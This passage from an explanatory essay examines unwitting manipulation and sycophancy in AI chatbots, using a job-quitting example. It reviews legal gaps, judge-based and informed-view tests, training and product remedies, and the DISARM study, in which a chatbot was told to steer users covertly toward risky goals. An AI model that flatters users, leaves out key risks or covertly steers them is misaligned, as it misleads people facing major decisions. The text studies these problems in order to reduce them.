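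| The deployer secretly told the chatbot to sell business-registration packages | The deployer acted intentionally | Possible, if serious losses were likely | Likely |
| A well-being chatbot pushes users into dangerous exercise, and the provider took no precautions | The provider was at least negligent | Likely, on the Commission's reading | Depends on what the company promised or sold |

It makes sense for a ban with such large fines to exclude mild cases. If it covered every lopsided answer, companies would probably add so many warnings that users stopped reading them. But neither Article 5 nor consumer law covers slanted advice that does moderate harm and doesn't promote a product, such as advice about a job or a quarrel with a friend. The developer is the only one who can correct such advice, but may have no legal duty to do so.

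Legislators who want to fill this gap could borrow from the European Union's bans on AI-generated sexual imagery, which took effect on 2 December 2026. A provider may not offer a system if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards, including ways to correct misuse that people observe or report. The provider doesn't have to intend the images. A similar rule for manipulation would be harder to apply, because people can usually recognise a sexual image, but an authority would need an agreed test to decide whether career advice is slanted.

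## How can unwitting manipulation be measured and reduced?

Regulators would need a reliable test for slanted advice to enforce a rule against it, and developers need one to train models not to give it. Reading the advice closely isn't enough, because whether it is manipulative can depend on context. Suppose a chatbot tells a man, "You said you wanted to be home more for the children." This is a fair reminder if he is considering a promotion that would take him away every weekend, but a guilt trip if he has just tried to cancel a family-planner app. Klenk concludes that software for spotting manipulative text would have to account for a lot of context that is hard to identify and represent.

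Even people who know the context disagree when they label manipulation. For *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, two of the researchers separately labelled 100 replies from a chatbot they had told to manipulate people, and their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49). A language model labelled the same replies, and its agreement with the researchers was barely above chance (0.01 to 0.11).

### Counting techniques

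The cheapest test counts persuasive or manipulative techniques. Researchers define a list of techniques, label a sample of replies by hand, and look for a model and prompt that reproduce the human labels well. That model, called the judge, then labels the remaining replies. *Spontaneous Persuasion* compared three inexpensive models, with and without worked examples and at three levels of randomness, before choosing Gemini 2.5 Flash.

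A developer can rerun this test on every new version of a model. But as the audit showed, such a count can include good reasons and miss omissions, and it doesn't measure effects on people.

The judge's accuracy is also hard to establish. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the judge did well on clear examples and badly on borderline ones, though the borderline set was deliberately difficult because it contained only replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Human raters did not provide a reliable standard for checking the judge either. On a small sample of these replies, experts had an agreement score of 0.15 with the judge and slightly below 0 with lay raters, where 0 is chance level.

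When manipulation is rare, even an accurate judge can be wrong about most of the replies it flags. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 replies are manipulative, and the judge catches 19 of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It then flags 68 replies, of which 49 (72%) are not manipulative, so a developer who trained against those flags would mostly be penalising non-manipulative replies. People can estimate how often the judge errs by reading a random sample of both flagged and unflagged replies.

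### Comparing the answer with one that reveals reasons

Klenk's tentative test compares the actual reply with one written only to reveal reasons. A tester could ask a model the payroll worker's question 50 times as usual and 50 more times with an instruction to set out the most important considerations on every side, then count how often each consideration appears in each set.

Suppose the closure rates appear in 45 of the instructed answers but only 8 of the ordinary ones. The model evidently has the information and can recognise that it matters, but usually leaves it out. This pattern is better evidence of indifference than a single omission, which could be due to ignorance. Lines that appear only in the ordinary answers, such as the one about courage, would also be worth examining.

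The test can't detect a fact that is missing from both sets of answers, so someone who knows about small businesses should check the list. Any two sets of answers will differ a little, so every model would seem manipulative if the tester counted every difference. The tester could compare two batches of instructed answers with each other and count only differences larger than those between the two batches. Both kinds of answer should be about the same length, because a short answer has to leave things out.

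Klenk also notes that researchers still need to specify what it means to reveal reasons. And because the test involves no readers, it can't show whether an omission changes anyone's decision.

### Comparing people with their informed selves

Tarsney's test measures a conversation's effect on people instead of examining its text. Researchers record what participants believe or would choose before and after the conversation. They then give participants the relevant public information and time to think, and ask what they now endorse. If the conversation tended to move participants further from their informed views, it misled them. The test can detect omissions, and researchers can use it without agreeing on a list of manipulative techniques.

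But people can judge badly even when they have all the evidence, and Tarsney accepts this to avoid paternalism. People may also keep believing what the chatbot told them, in which case their supposedly informed view is already slanted.

The main obstacle is the amount of human work required, which Tarsney estimates at thousands of hours or more for each model. Companies can also cheaply make many customised versions of each model. The test therefore seems most useful for answering a few important questions and for checking whether less laborious tests give the right results.

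### A study of the job question

A small study of this kind could recruit 1,000 employed adults who have seriously considered starting a business. They would rank three options for the next six months: staying in their job, trying the business at weekends, or resigning. They would also estimate the chance that the business would last five years.

A randomly chosen half would then spend 15 minutes discussing the decision with an ordinary chatbot that had not been told to persuade anyone. The control group would spend the same time on an unrelated task. Both groups would then repeat their rankings and estimates.

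Next, everyone would get an hour to read an information pack and a night to think about it. The pack would cover closure rates, typical earnings, how long it takes to find clients, and how satisfied self-employed people are. Its writers could easily slant it, so a small-business adviser and a debt counsellor might write it together, with each free to add anything the other left out. The next day, participants would give their final rankings and estimates.

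The main outcome would be the share of people who switched their top choice during the first session to an option they ranked lower once informed. Some of the control group would do this too, because people change their minds without any advice. Suppose 8% of the control group and 16% of the chatbot group did so. With 400 people finishing in each group, the margin of error on the 8-point difference would be about 4.5 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. If the chatbot group's figure were 10%, the researchers couldn't distinguish the 2-point difference from chance.

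Researchers should also count people who switched to an option they ranked higher once they were informed. A chatbot that misled 16% of people and helped 30% might do more good than harm, but its developer would still need to find out whom it misled.

The estimates would provide a finer measure. Researchers could calculate how far each person's estimate after the first session was from their informed estimate, then compare the average distance in the two groups. People are often wrong even without a chatbot's influence, so the control group's average wouldn't be zero, and only the difference between the groups could be attributed to the chatbot. In the control group of the DISARM study, changes in belief had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25 points on a 100-point scale. With a similar spread here, 400 people per group would give about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference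 of 5 points.

Random assignment also lets the researchers check for lingering influence. Both groups would read the same pack, so their final rankings should be similar on average. If noticeably more of the chatbot group still wanted to resign, the conversation had probably affected their informed views, and the control group's final rankings would be a better standard. The researchers would also have to check who did not return on the second day, in case the people the chatbot had made most enthusiastic had dropped out.

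Paying participants for two hours each at $14 an hour, the rate in the DISARM study, would cost up to $28,000 for one question and one model. Testing five models on 20 questions, with one control group per question, would cost about $1.7 million. A large developer could afford this before a major release, but probably not for every update.

### Changing the training

Raters normally judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating what happens after the advice and then collecting the rating with hindsight. Ordinary feedback training produced higher immediate satisfaction, but hindsight training did better on later ratings and on a measure of how much the advice benefited the user. For career advice, the simulated businesses would have to fail about as often as real ones, or the later ratings would reward the same optimism that immediate ratings do.

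Penalising models for agreeing too readily can also make them less likely to accept good corrections. A model that changes its answer after an objection may be giving in to pressure or accepting a good correction. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured these separately in four small open models. When a model had answered a factual question correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer without evidence. When it had answered incorrectly, it received a note with evidence for the right answer.

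The researchers then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points.

| Type of question | Giving in to pressure | Accepting evidence from a reference note | Accepting the same evidence as the user's own claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
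| Maths problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |

The training worked well for obscure facts, but it made the model much more stubborn on fact-checking and maths. In a conversation about careers, that stubbornness could lead a chatbot to ignore a user who explains that she already has two clients and a year's savings.

Training Llama-3.1-8B on both behaviours together improved both on three of the four types of question. Qwen3-8B was the least likely to give in before training, but training it to resist pressure made it give in more on all four types. Training it on both behaviours improved both on only one type, and only slightly. Developers therefore need to test for stubbornness as well as sycophancy, and can't assume that a method that works on one model will work on another.

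Sycophancy and willingness to accept corrections seem to depend on some of the same parts of a model. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that removing a tiny set of weights made open models much less sycophantic, but also less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. But the overlap may be partial. Yao and colleagues found that base models shift their answers towards claims in a prompt but mostly keep them when a user merely objects, so a model can apparently respond to information without giving in to pressure.

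Yang and colleagues recommend addressing sycophancy earlier, when choosing data for pre-training and fine-tuning, because much of the sycophancy they measured was present before the preference stage. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead labels training examples by how much the evaluator rewards agreement, then runs the finished model with the label for an evaluator who doesn't reward it at all. The researchers tested this method on one-digit sums, a very different task from giving career advice.

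Developers can also write principles and have a model criticise and revise draft answers according to them, then use the revised answers for training. A rule such as "mention the main risk of any large step you recommend" would address the omission in the reply to the payroll worker. Outsiders can read a published rule and object to it, which is harder to do with thousands of raters' preferences.

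El-Sayed and colleagues survey this and other remedies without testing them. They mention a conjecture that training a model to avoid a behaviour can make that behaviour easier to elicit with some prompts, but it is unclear how often this happens.

### Changing the product

A deployer that can't retrain a model can still change its instructions. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), users stated a false belief along with their question. An instruction against sycophancy raised Qwen's share of correct answers by up to 7.2 percentage points, with the largest gain when the model reasoned before answering. However, reasoning was not a reliable remedy by itself, because it made all three models tested more likely to adopt the user's false belief when they were initially unsure.

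Instructions are quick and easy to change, but El-Sayed and colleagues describe them as fragile, and it is often hard to tell why one works. Deployers should therefore retest them whenever the underlying model changes.

The chatbot could also be instructed to give the strongest reason against its own recommendation. Evans and colleagues, whom Tarsney discusses, suggest that users ask a truthful model whether they would change their minds after researching the question for a day. A product could ask this automatically after giving advice about a major decision, and show the user the answer. Tarsney objects that users may not think to ask, and that a capable system could mislead them without saying anything false. Automating the question addresses only the first objection.

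Stated uncertainty can help too if it matches how reliable the answer is, as Steyvers and colleagues found for factual questions.

Product teams also need a measure other than time spent or return visits. They could ask users later whether a piece of advice still seems good. They could also ask what users wish they had known, which could reveal what the advice left out.

### Warning users and exposing tactics

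The strongest result of any user-side remedy comes from the October 2026 test of DISARM, an interface that labels manipulative tactics during a conversation. The researchers told Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to steer people towards a hidden harmful goal, such as taking high risks with their money. All 488 participants discussed a topic of their choice with this chatbot, and 238 used DISARM.

After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM warned users that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then tagged replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could click on a reply to see the relevant phrase, how it might affect them and what hidden goal it might serve. A summary styled like a nutrition label counted the tags across the conversation.

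People moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. With DISARM, they also rated the chatbot's intentions lower, at 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0. But they challenged its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages, and carried on without any resistance in about 40%.

This is a large effect, but it doesn't show that such an interface would work against unwitting manipulation. DISARM's tags came from the chatbot's own plan, in which it chose a tactic before writing each reply. The chatbot in the job example has no such plan, and the researchers' attempt to detect tactics from the text alone did hardly better than chance.

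The study also had no honest chatbot for comparison. People may have discounted everything the chatbot said after reading the warning, in which case the same interface could lead them to reject good advice. To find out, researchers could show some people false warnings about a reliable chatbot and see whether they still believed its accurate claims. They would also need to test the warning, the tags and the summary separately, because the warning alone might account for most of the effect.

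More simply, users can ask a question instead of stating a view. *SWAY* (Hong et al., 2026) found that models were substantially more sycophantic when the prompt was not a question, and that writing in the first person made this worse. "What should someone consider before leaving a secure job to start a business?" may therefore get a more balanced answer than "I think I should quit." However, people who are excited or upset are probably the least likely to remember to do this.

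### Defensive systems and disclosure

Tarsney proposes using other AI systems to do some of this checking. These "defensive systems" would read a model's output, judge whether it was likely to mislead, and add the missing context. For the reply to the payroll worker, such a system could add a short note with the closure rates and a question about her savings. Defensive systems could also look for patterns across many replies from the same model or company.

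Developers could train a system to write these notes by rewarding notes that move people towards the views they reach after careful research. Studies to find out what those views are would be expensive, but Tarsney suggests running them only about once per generation of AI systems. Alternatively, people could research a statement themselves and then rate how helpful the note was. Governments could require such notes, companies could adopt them voluntarily, or charities could offer them as browser add-ons.

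The defensive system would itself have to be accurate and neutral. If its developer trained it on the same kind of approval, it might omit the same facts or favor the same bold recommendations. Tarsney would require such notes only with very strong assurance that the training was politically and ideologically neutral, for example because the feedback came from a random sample of the population.

Tarsney would also require AI-written content to come with the exact model version, the prompt, and the full unedited output, perhaps through a QR code. If a deployer had secretly told a chatbot to sell business-registration packages, disclosing the prompt would expose that instruction. But in the job example, the prompt would show only an ordinary question and an instruction to be helpful.

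Disclosing the model version would help against unwitting manipulation, because a default habit becomes visible only across many conversations. If researchers found that one version rarely mentioned the risks of quitting a job, they could warn its users, provided the developer hadn't already replaced it. Tarsney suggests that regulators could require tests before release and publish the results. Disclosure would be much harder to enforce for models that anyone can download and run.

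### The costs of correction

A developer could avoid most complaints about manipulation by making its chatbot too bland to influence anyone. But if it gave the payroll worker six caveats and no recommendation, she would learn little about what to do. She might also switch to a rival chatbot that flattered her, so a developer that corrects its model when its competitors don't could lose users without protecting them.

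Requiring counterarguments can create false balance. Someone who asks whether to see a doctor about a mole that has changed colour doesn't need the case for ignoring it. A model instructed to always give both sides equal space would break the norm of proportion.

Comfort is harder to get right. Suppose a widower asks whether he should have made his wife see a doctor sooner. A chatbot trained to avoid validation might list the symptoms he missed. If he couldn't reasonably have known, telling him so would be kinder and more accurate. A developer can partly resolve this by separating comfort from approval of a plan. The chatbot could console him about his wife's death and still ask him to hold off on selling the house next week.

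Every correction also depends on someone's idea of what a good answer includes. A developer that values security might train its model to mention the risks of leaving a job but not the risks of staying. This would introduce a new slant, which the developer might not notice because it matched the developer's own views.

Testing against people's own informed views reduces this danger, although someone still has to choose what information people receive. Developers can also test a question in reverse. If a hospital payroll worker asks whether to quit and start a bookkeeping business, the reverse is a bookkeeping business owner asking whether to close it and take a secure payroll job at a hospital. If the model warns the payroll worker about giving up her salary but doesn't warn the owner about giving up her clients, the developer has probably replaced a bias toward bold choices with a bias toward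 salaried jobs.
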